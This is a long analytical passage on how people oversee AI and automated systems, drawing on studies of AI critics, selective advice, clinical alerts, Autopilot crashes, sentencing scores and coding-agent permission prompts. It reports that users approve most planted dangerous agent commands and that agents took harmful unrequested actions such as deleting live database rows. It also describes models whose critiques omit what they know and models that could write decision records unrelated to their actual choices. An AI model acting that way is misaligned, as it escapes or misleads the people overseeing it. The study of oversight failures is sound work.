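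Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea at OpenAI with summaries of stories and articles. Paid reviewers had to list as many problems with each summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

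Reviewers with critiques reported about 50% more problems than reviewers working alone. They also gave the model's summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. Neither result shows whether critiques helped reviewers find real problems, because a reviewer who accepted every complaint would also report more problems and give lower ratings.

So the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. The writers then checked whether the reviewers had found the flaw and whether each of their other criticisms was valid.

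| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

This is good evidence of better detection, because reviewers found many more of the hidden flaws while the share of bad criticisms hardly changed. The number of bad criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary on these figures, because reviewers made more criticisms of every kind. Someone has to follow up the bad criticisms, and that extra work matters more in a hospital than in an experiment on summaries.

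The test with deliberate flaws couldn't show how critiques affect sound work, because every summary in it was flawed. The model also had to produce critiques whether or not a summary deserved any. The wrist system is right in 90 of its 100 discharges, so a critic that objected to all of them would raise 90 pointless objections. The radiologist's responses to those would affect the total at least as much as her responses to the other ten.

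Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models' written critiques left out relevant information the models had. Models were better at picking out poor summaries when they only had to judge whether a summary had flaws than when they had to write a critique of it, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. In such cases, a low confidence score might warn the overseer of a problem that the written critique missed.

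### Critics that look for bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model and harder tasks in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, while others started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

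One piece of code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's location began with that name. CriticGPT generated a comment that an attacker could get around the check by using another folder whose name also began with "safedir". This case declaration is especially useful because a programmer can confirm it almost at once and it also recommends a better check.

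Working alone, CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the contractors did in code where other people had inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments without help, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

The researchers also used code with naturally occurring errors that an earlier reviewer had caught. For this code, they measured how complete each review was and how often it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

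| Who wrote the review | Completeness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | Higher | In between |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as with a contractor | Most |

The contractors improved on CriticGPT's reviews mainly by deleting comments. They seldom added their own, and their reviews were no more complete than the ones CriticGPT wrote alone. With a good enough critic, the overseer's job may shift from looking for errors to rejecting false claims of error. That work is still valuable, but it gives the overseer less reason to look for errors the critic missed.

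A developer can also choose how many comments the critic makes. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would be best for the people using the critiques. The best setting for the radiologist would depend on how quickly she could dismiss a false objection and how bad it would be to miss a true one.

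CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

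The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average to begin with. A persuasive critique could also have led some reviewers to give a lower rating. In about three-quarters of the cases CriticGPT reported, the second reviewer did not find that the critique had revealed a serious problem. These results therefore don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding flaws.

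### Stronger critics and the people who check them

Later models can find errors in much longer documents. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they often found different errors.

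All seven errors that went undetected were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The two hospital teams that analysed antibiotics also left something out, as neither listed missed doses. A reader has nothing to object to when information is missing, and this seems to be true of software as well.

Litvak measured detection but not false alarms. Pooling the systems would also pool their mistaken objections, so an editor might have to read hundreds of comments to find the 93 good ones. Without the number of false alarms, nobody can tell whether the combined list would save the editor any time.

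People also make mistakes when they check a critic. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a panel of three language-model agents that assesses teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in the panel's output and asked experts whether they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, so they had some ability to tell good output from bad. But if one in ten of the panel's outputs were wrong, then for every 100 outputs the experts would catch 4.4 errors and object to nine correct outputs. About two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

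The experts seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the panel's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the panel was wrong and 17% where it was right. *EduPanel* takes this as a sign that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But some experts may have had no reason to change their rating because it was already correct.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the most worrying result. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. If the radiologist, who is right 70% of the time alone, began to copy a system that is right 90% of the time, her accuracy would rise as she copied it more often, but she would catch fewer of the ten errors it makes in every 100 cases. A hospital that tracked only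 her accuracy would not notice that she was getting worse at catching those errors, which is what it employs her as an overseer to do.

### Withholding advice unless it is likely to help

A doubtful recommendation can still sway the person who reads it, as happened with the mammogram readers. Withholding the recommendation removes that influence, but it is hard to know when to withhold it, because the right choice depends on whether the overseer would do better than the system in that case.

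Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built this comparison into the software. Participants on Mechanical Turk read a description of a defendant and estimated the risk, from 0% to 100%, that the defendant would break the conditions of release before trial. An algorithm estimated the same risk. A separate program then used the defendant's details and both estimates to decide whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate, and did so only when it predicted that the algorithm would be more accurate. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants in a similar task.

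The researchers assigned 1,096 people to five groups, and each person judged 50 defendants. They scored each estimate with the formula Hathidara used to reward forecasts, which gives a perfect estimate a score of 1.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Exact acceptance of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
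| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better program could gain. The real program was right 74% of the time about whether to show the advice, and it raised the score significantly above that of always showing it. Hiding advice at random gave a lower score than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases.

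Making advice rarer was enough to raise acceptance rates. Participants who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly as given in 31% of the cases where it differed from their own. Those who saw it only in randomly chosen cases did so 68% of the time. Within the random group, people who happened to receive less advice also accepted a larger share of it. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. It helps when the software withholds bad advice, but choosing the wrong cases to withhold is dangerous because people would also accept the remaining mistakes more readily.

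### Fewer false alarms, more missed offenders

Noti and Chen also reported two kinds of final error, so we can see what the better score consisted of. They counted any estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the conditions. About a third of the defendants broke them. The reported error rates convert to roughly the following numbers per 100 defendants.

| | Always advised | Advised when likely to help |
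|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated high risk | 25.6 | 15.4 |
| Wrongly rated low risk | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Total errors | 39.3 | 32.2 |

People made about seven fewer errors with selective advice, but they also missed about three more defendants who went on to break the conditions. Part of the improvement therefore came from lower estimates of risk. Selective advice is worse overall if missing one such defendant is more than about 3.3 times as bad as wrongly rating one high risk. Many hospitals would consider a missed fracture more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless X-ray, so they would have to train the program to account for how bad each type of error is, as well as for accuracy.

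People given selective advice also kept a skill that those given constant advice seemed to lose. The algorithm never gave a risk of exactly zero. People without advice gave zeros in about one case in ten, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped giving zeros, even in the estimates they made before seeing it. People with selective advice gave zeros about as often as people with no advice, and these estimates were also more accurate than their others. An overseer who learns to imitate the system will become worse at noticing its errors, and anyone measuring how often the two agree would mistake this for progress.

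The comparison requires the overseer to judge every case first. A radiologist with 30 seconds for an image may not have time for that. The hospital would also need thousands of past readings by its own radiologists, with known outcomes, to train the program.

### How abstention affects the next recommendation

An overseer who has seen the system abstain may treat its later advice differently. They could decide that the system is careful and find the rest of its advice more credible, or decide that it isn't much use.

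Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice if it gave any, and could then change their mind. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw the message "No advice available" in two of the middle four decisions. But the researchers chose those two decisions at random, to measure the effect of abstention itself. In the last two decisions, both groups received advice that differed from their first choice.

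| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skill highly | Accepted 38.2% | Accepted 53.3% |
| Everyone else | Accepted 73.4% | Accepted 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, although the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. People's response to abstention seemed to depend on their confidence in their own skill, because their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they responded.

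Abstention seems to have kept confident people open to the AI's advice. One group always received advice, while the other had an AI that sometimes abstained. When confident people's first answers were wrong, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates until the first abstention, or the matching point for the group that always received advice. After that, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice and rose slightly, from 61% to 67%, in the group that had seen the AI abstain. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the lower mental effort that confident people reported when the AI sometimes abstained. However, in their own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of a difference of about 15.

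All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so accepting more of it could never lead to a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether confident people had become better judges of advice or just more willing to follow it. Noti and Chen's random group gives some reason to suspect that they had just become more willing to follow it.

In the worst case for the hospital, abstention makes the radiologist accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that when a recommendation conflicts with her first judgement, she now switches to it 53.3% of the time instead of 38.2%. Among the 84 wrists not in plaster, she would initially disagree with about 24.6 right recommendations and 1.4 wrong ones, so switching more often would add 3.7 correct decisions and lose 0.2. Among the 16 wrists in plaster, she would initially disagree with 2.4 right recommendations and 5.6 wrong ones,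 so switching more often would lose about 0.5 correct decisions on balance. A system that abstained on wrists in plaster would produce the gain on the other wrists and avoid this loss, but one that abstained on other wrists and kept advising on those in plaster would make her trust it more where it is least reliable.

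## What happens to declared limits in everyday use?

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but doctors, drivers and judges may see the same messages for years. Hospital records, crash investigations and court data give some evidence of how they respond. Researchers didn't assign them different messages, however, so this evidence shows more reliably that people didn't heed a limit than why they didn't.

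### Ten million alerts in 30 days

The decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the subject of the MIT hazard analysis, interrupts clinicians with alerts. It might warn a doctor that a new prescription is dangerous with a drug the patient already takes. Like a case declaration, such an alert concerns the case at hand and arrives at the moment of decision, though it casts doubt on the doctor's order rather than on the system's own recommendation. The alerts therefore show how people treat messages of this kind when they get many of them.

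In March 2026, Thomas, Kim and colleagues reported in *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* that the software had produced 10 million alerts in 30 days, or nearly four a second. Clinicians overrode the vast majority, meaning they dismissed the alert and carried on. When people see many unhelpful alerts, they stop paying attention to the useful ones as well, which is usually called alert fatigue.

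The VA has two figures for how often clinicians override alerts, and neither measures it well. The first is 85.1%, across all agencies and rules. A handful of rules account for much of that, including several about business processes rather than clinical care. If, for example, rules like these produced 80% of all alerts and clinicians overrode 95% of those, the override rate for the remaining alerts would be only about 46%.

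The second figure, 92%, includes informational notices whose only button is OK. The software records clicking it as an override, even if the clinician read the notice and found it useful. Nobody at the VA is responsible for calculating a rate for the alerts that call for clinical action.

Thomas and colleagues treat the 85–92% of alerts that were overridden as nuisance alerts, meaning alerts that are false or need no action. But a doctor in a hurry may override a correct alert and miss its warning. By the paper's benchmarks, a nuisance rate above about 10% can measurably impair people's performance, and a rate above 10–30% is often worse than having no alerts. Yet even a true nuisance rate of 92% could be tolerable if the other 8% of alerts prevented serious injuries and dismissing the rest took a second each. The VA would need experts to review a sample of overridden alerts and check what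 happened to the patients. Without such data, the figures show an overloaded system but not how many patients the overrides harmed.

### How ignored alerts lead to fewer alerts, or more

Overrides can be useful feedback. If clinicians reject nearly every alert from one rule, someone can fix or delete the rule, which leaves clinicians with fewer alerts and more time for each. The VA already collects the data for this, but studying it is outside the scope of the small team that maintains the rules. The VA also deletes data periodically, so nobody can tell whether clinicians are ignoring more alerts than they did a year ago.

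Where nobody makes that correction, ignored alerts can lead to more alerts. In an invented example, a doctor has time to read 20 alerts a shift. The software shows her 20, eight of which matter, and she reads them all. After investigating a patient's injury, a committee adds a rule that would have caught the problem, raising the total to 80 alerts a shift, ten of which matter. If she still reads 20 and can't tell in advance which matter, she will see on average 2.5 of those ten.

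The rule detected two more real problems per shift, so the committee could show that it works. But the doctor now sees 5.5 fewer important alerts than before. When the committee investigates the next injury, it may well find that something went unnoticed, and adding another rule will seem like the obvious answer. A hospital that added a note to the wrist system after every missed fracture would run the same risk.

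Thomas and colleagues recommend appointing rule owners to monitor how often clinicians follow each rule. They also recommend replacing lone OK buttons, which they think encourage habitual clicking, with choices such as "Accept" and "Ignore", and asking clinicians why they reject an alert. The answers could help an owner tell whether clinicians reject an alert because the rule is bad or because they are busy. At the present volume, however, the software would have to display the question about 8.5 million times a month. The VA would need to silence the worst rules first, or ask about only a sample of rejected alerts.

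Gaps in what the software checks, like overloaded servers, can make the absence of an alert misleading. In another of the team's scenarios, the software checks each new drug only against those already active in the patient's record, so a doctor who orders two incompatible drugs in the same session gets no alert.

### Limits stated in a car's manual

Doctors at the VA see an alert as they place an order, but drivers of partly automated cars may have read about a limit months earlier, or never. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died when his Tesla Model S hit a truck turning across its path near Williston, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Tesla had not designed it to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and it did not brake.

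The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not enforce them, examined what Tesla had told drivers. The owner's manual had ten pages on driver assistance, with 16 warnings and four cautions. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) calls such statements soft constraints, as opposed to hard constraints, which the car itself enforces.

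| Subject | Instruction in the manual | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads | Allowed it wherever the system could detect lane markings |
| Hands | Keep them on the wheel at all times | Above 45 mph, gave a first warning after one to five minutes without them |
| Attention | Stay fully attentive | Measured only the force of the driver's hands on the wheel |

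Limited-access roads have entry and exit ramps, which keep out crossing traffic. The fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Florida happened on US Highway 27A, which is not a limited-access road. A driver could have read the manual and still misjudged whether automatic steering was allowed there, because one sentence allowed it on "highways and limited-access roads", while another specified highways with ramps. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt read out contradictory instructions from the manual, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). The sentences the NTSB quotes also leave out the most important reason for the rule, which is that the system couldn't reliably respond to crossing vehicles.

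The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, about 1% of the time. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and sounded a chime six of those times. It never sounded the second, louder chime, so he apparently touched the wheel after each warning. The car counted this as complying, even though he also needed to watch the road. The NTSB concluded that force on the wheel is a poor measure of whether a driver is paying attention.

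### Whether the manual was enough

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver use it in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance. EHS Today (2017) reported the board's finding that his use of the system showed a lack of understanding of its limits. To rely less on drivers, the board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

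The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can take enforcement action against carmakers, had already investigated the same system and found no trend pointing to a safety defect. NHTSA acknowledged in its report that Tesla's information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be", but credited the company with describing the system's limits in manuals and on-screen warnings, according to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer*. NHTSA was looking for a defect and the NTSB for ways to prevent another crash, but even so, they gave the manual very different weight. The NTSB's view is closer to the order of risk controls for medical devices, which puts information for users last.

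Tesla could technically have enforced the limit, because Autopilot already used satellite positioning and road data to identify the type of road. But the software classed US Highway 27A as a "preferred" road and would have let the car travel there at up to 90 mph. A restriction based on that category would have left Autopilot available at the site of the crash, so an effective one would have had to use the manual's narrower definition.

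Tesla changed its hands-off warnings but still let drivers use automatic steering on any road with adequate lane markings. From September 2016, three warnings on one trip would switch off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Above 45 mph on preferred roads, the first warning came after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. A United Nations rule adopted at about that time was much stricter, requiring a visual warning after 15 seconds and the system to switch itself off after a minute.

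In a later crash in Culver City, California, a Tesla on Autopilot ran into a stationary fire engine. The driver told the NTSB that he had received an owner's manual but not read it. He had, however, researched the technology before buying the car and chosen a Tesla for its Autopilot. The board again blamed both overreliance and a design that allowed him to disengage from driving, according to E&E News' *Feds*.

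The case of one driver who didn't read his manual doesn't show how many others read theirs. Investigators start from crashes, so they miss drivers who read about a limit and switched the system off in time. To measure whether the manual worked, they would need data on what drivers in general had read and how they used Autopilot on each kind of road. The NTSB's 2017 investigation listed the lack of such exposure data among its safety issues.

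### What regulators did next

Fortune (2019) reported that by September 2019 Tesla had not responded to the recommendation on restricting use, while the NTSB classed other carmakers' responses as acceptable. That year, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida. After investigating a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked for a federal evaluation of Autopilot's operating limits and how foreseeable its misuse was, according to the NTSB's 2020 report and CollisionWeek (2020). The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* also lists a request that federal agencies verify carmakers' safeguards against use in unsuitable conditions.

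The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away, and the cars' driver monitoring missed glances away from the road, according to CNN (2026). Spotlight PA (2026) quotes a concern that some of these systems struggle to detect stationary objects, and that carmakers disclose this only in a manual that many drivers never read in full.

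An earlier or clearer declaration might not have helped in Philadelphia, where the driver was intoxicated and using a phone. In March 2026, the NTSB called for stronger federal standards for partial automation, better driver monitoring and changes to BlueCruise. ArcaMax reported that NHTSA's investigation of the two crashes was still open that spring, and also mentioned earlier recalls of Teslas for disregarding traffic laws.

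### A checked box in Virginia

Judges in Virginia's courts saw a recommendation with no declaration of where it might be wrong. The state uses a risk score to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could receive an alternative to prison. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a checked box on the cover sheet of the sentencing guidelines read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and a judge who wanted the score behind it had to page through the worksheets.

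Virginia required written reasons only for sentences outside the range in the guidelines. When the box recommending an alternative punishment was checked, the range expanded to include that punishment. A judge could then follow the recommendation or impose the usual sentence without giving written reasons. The state counted both as compliance in its annual report, so a high compliance rate was little guide to what judges thought of the recommendations.

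In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to a risk assessment tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The state had explicitly intended the tool to reduce the prison population, according to Stevenson's abstract for Harvard's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

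At equal risk scores, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants. According to Lumbroso's account of the study, the gap persisted after the researchers allowed for the guidelines and for differences between judges. They also built an alternative score that included race, in case Black defendants were riskier than their official scores implied, but it barely changed the estimate.

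A second disparity was in the score itself. Black defendants were ten percentage points less likely to be classed as low risk, and so to qualify for the checked box, than white defendants whose guidelines recommended the same sentence. Being young raised a defendant's risk score, but judges were more lenient with young defendants. Those judges may have considered young people less to blame, which a risk score can't measure.

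The study does not show that requiring reasons, or declaring the score's weaknesses, would have reduced the gap. A declaration about the score could have alerted judges to the second disparity, but the 12–24% gap arose between defendants with the same score. It came from how judges used their discretion, so even a perfect description of the tool's failure modes would not have covered it. Judges who had to write reasons might have reconsidered some sentences, or might have found acceptable reasons for the sentences they already intended to give. Lumbroso, who favours recording reasons, concedes this. The study also does not establish that the tool widened the gap, because the estimated change after its adoption was small and not statistically significant.

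A statistical study of many sentences revealed the pattern, but because the reasons were missing, nobody could go back to one defendant's file and find out why the judge had ignored the box.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

People who let coding agents edit files and run commands now make similar decisions many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Claude Code used to ask by default for approval before every file change and shell command. The prompt appears just before the action, like an alert at the VA, and the user can approve it without giving a reason, like a judge in Virginia. It shows the proposed action, which isn't the same as declaring what could go wrong.

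Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Users could approve that many without being careless. If five of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. Readers can conclude little from the approval rate, or from the VA's override rate, without knowing how many decisions were right.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with commands it knew to be dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

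The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alert fatigue, but some of it could reflect which testers were still being compared, because people who click through prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Giving every tester the dangerous command after a randomly chosen number of prompts would help separate the two explanations. The testers were also working in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at home. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

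Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the figures to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. An independent team should repeat the test. But even if the true detection rate were three times as high, people would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands, which is too many for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

Real sessions provide weaker evidence in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged and users had approved manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. A language model judged the sessions, and flagged sessions are unlikely to be typical, so 6.3% is not the rate for ordinary use.

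Users can also turn the prompts off, whereas clinicians at the VA can't turn off an alert they find tiresome. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Here, ignoring warnings does lead to fewer of them, but the user removes the important ones along with the rest. A rule owner at the VA could at least check which alerts had been useful before deleting any.

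Users treat an agent's plans quite differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often, and users can more easily tell whether a plan matches what they asked for than whether a shell command will delete the wrong folder. The contrast suggests that people will engage with an approval request they can judge. It doesn't show that they are good at finding dangerous plans, since many rejections may mean only that the user wanted something else.

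Reviewing the plan also protects the user only if the agent then follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They use the term "approval fatigue" for the way repeated prompts wear users down. They argue that the problem gets worse with use, because people who do less of the work themselves lose the skill and awareness they need to check it. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, so it makes such a long-term decline plausible among users of coding agents but does not measure it.

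Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when those actions could change important live systems. This advice can be consistent with its test results if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to work out what each command would do. The testers encountered the dangerous command in a long series of prompts, and nothing on the screen marked it as one to read carefully.

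## What must a declaration contain to be checked and acted on?

Marking that command "possibly dangerous" might have made more testers stop, but they would still have had to work out what the danger was and what to do about it. Cabrera and colleagues used earlier research to derive three principles for writing a more useful message. It should be actionable, so people can decide whether to override the AI and what to do instead. It should be simple, because one study they cite found that people who saw more detail about a model were worse at noticing its errors. It should be significant, covering only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, to avoid alert fatigue.

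The principles can conflict, because adding the next step to a message makes it longer. Cabrera and colleagues call them an initial set. Their experiment didn't compare descriptions that followed a principle with descriptions that broke it, so it can't show how much each principle contributes.

The principles also include no way to find out whether a declaration is false. For example, a message about plaster can be short and practical, address a serious problem, and still name the wrong group of patients.

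### The condition that would change a choice

Lumbroso, who criticised Virginia's unexplained checkbox, proposes that every consequential choice in delegated work should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form a third party can test. He argues that anyone who prefers A to B for a reason relies on some fact, and that if that fact changed, the preference would reverse or at least need another look. Someone who would have approved A whatever the facts had no such reason, and Lumbroso calls that approval a rubber stamp. An outsider who sees only "A, approved" can't tell a rubber stamp from a considered decision.

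He recommends a record with five parts. The table is a shortened version of his example, a decision about how a phone app should keep users logged in. After login, the app holds a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is.

| Part | Login example |
|---|---|
| Options | A: short-lived tokens that the app keeps renewing. B: long-lived tokens. C: a session that the server looks up on every request |
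| Recommendation | A |
| Rationale | Tokens suit a phone app. A stolen token does more damage under B. C is the simplest but suits a phone app badly |
| Confidence | Medium to high, because the team has never built the part that detects reuse of a stolen token |
| Falsifier | If a security review requires a cancelled login to stop working at the next request, or if a web app replaces the phone app, choose C |

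The falsifier is the condition that would lead someone to revise the recommendation. It works here because it concerns a real difference between the options. Under C, the server checks on each request whether someone has cancelled the login, and under A it doesn't. An earlier version based the choice on how often users would need to log in again, but A and C both allowed seven days, so that gave no reason to prefer either. Lumbroso corrected it.

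### Predicting a change, then making it

Lumbroso's test of such a record has two parts. In the first, a reader who took no part in the work sees only the record and a description of a change to the task. The reader predicts whether the choice would stay the same and points to whatever in the record supports the prediction.

| Change to the task | What the reader should predict |
|---|---|
| Security review requires cancelled logins to stop working at the next request | Switch to C |
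| The team adds a web app alongside the phone app | Reopen the choice |
| The team turns out to have built the reuse detector before | Keep A, with more confidence |
| The app gets a new colour scheme | Keep A |

The web app is the hardest of these because the falsifier covers only a web app that replaces the phone app. The reader has to notice that the rationale depended on the phone app and is now weaker.

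A system could learn to write convincing records that have nothing to do with its choices, so the second part checks the predictions against behaviour. The tester gives the same version of the model the original task and the changed task in separate, fresh sessions, without showing it the record in either. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Model switches to C | Model keeps A |
|---|---|---|
| Reader predicted a switch | The security rule changes and the choice changes with it | The security rule changes and nothing happens, so the stated condition may have been decorative |
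| Reader predicted no switch | The colour scheme changes and so does the choice, so the model may have had an unstated reason | The colour scheme changes and the choice stays the same |

A failed prediction is a reason to investigate. A model that keeps A under the new security rule might have found a way to add the missing check, and Lumbroso would report that result separately. Lumbroso would also report separately any case where the reader can't make a prediction from the record, instead of counting it as "no switch". A successful prediction shows only that the record matches the model's behaviour, and the choice could still be a bad one.

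Testers also have to repeat the runs. Suppose the model picks A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time, whatever the colour scheme. One run on each version of the task would then give different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a tester could mistake chance for a hidden reason.

Lumbroso has not yet run the test, even on the login example. His supporting cases come from his own projects, including a phone app that AI systems built for him and whose code he did not read. He presents these cases as illustrations. He had no comparison group, and a skilled user with a capable model might have done as well without the records.

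One of Lumbroso's cases, which readers can inspect, involves a public tool he maintains that frees disk space on machines used for testing software. A draft record recommended turning one option off by default, until a collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off since 2022. The record now includes both the recommendation and its withdrawal. The recommendation relied on a false claim, which the collaborator could check because somebody had written it down. So a record may be useful partly because it contains factual claims that other people can check, even if nobody ever tests its falsifier.

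### Rebuttals and defeaters

Lumbroso credits the idea to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of arguments also underlies the safety cases that engineers write. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. In Toulmin's model, a claim rests on data and on a warrant, which is the reason to think the data support the claim. A qualifier states how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal gives the circumstances in which it might not hold. For the wrist system, an example would be that no break is visible and breaks usually show on X-rays, so this wrist is probably not broken, unless a cast hides the bone. Lumbroso matches his confidence statement to the qualifier and his falsifier to the rebuttal.

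Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater, the same term Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use for a reason to doubt a system's output. Rebutting defeaters challenge a claim, and undercutting defeaters challenge the step that leads to it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) also lists undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence. For the wrist system, an undermining defeater would be that the X-ray was taken before the fall.

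*Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* points out that a rebutting defeater is narrower than Toulmin's rebuttal, which makes the vocabulary confusing. "Unless a cast hides the bone" is a rebuttal in Toulmin's sense, but safety engineers would call it an undercutting defeater.

Engineers can build confidence in a claim by eliminating the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the "absence of doubt". But engineers can eliminate only the doubts they find. One of the antibiotic teams in the FMEA study could have dismissed all 50 failures on its list and had no doubts left, even though it had missed 33 failures that the other team listed. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) therefore recommends that engineers search for defeaters systematically and document the search, as they do for hazards. It suggests,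 for example, building a countercase, which is a full argument that the system is unsafe.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each possible defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The team can draw declarations from the accepted doubts, because it has already identified them and decided to release the system anyway.

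*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording defeaters. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater begins "Unless" and names unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including how serious it is, where it applies, what risk remains after mitigation and what should prompt engineers to re-examine it. Scope is especially important because nobody can disprove a defeater that might apply anywhere. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help their users.

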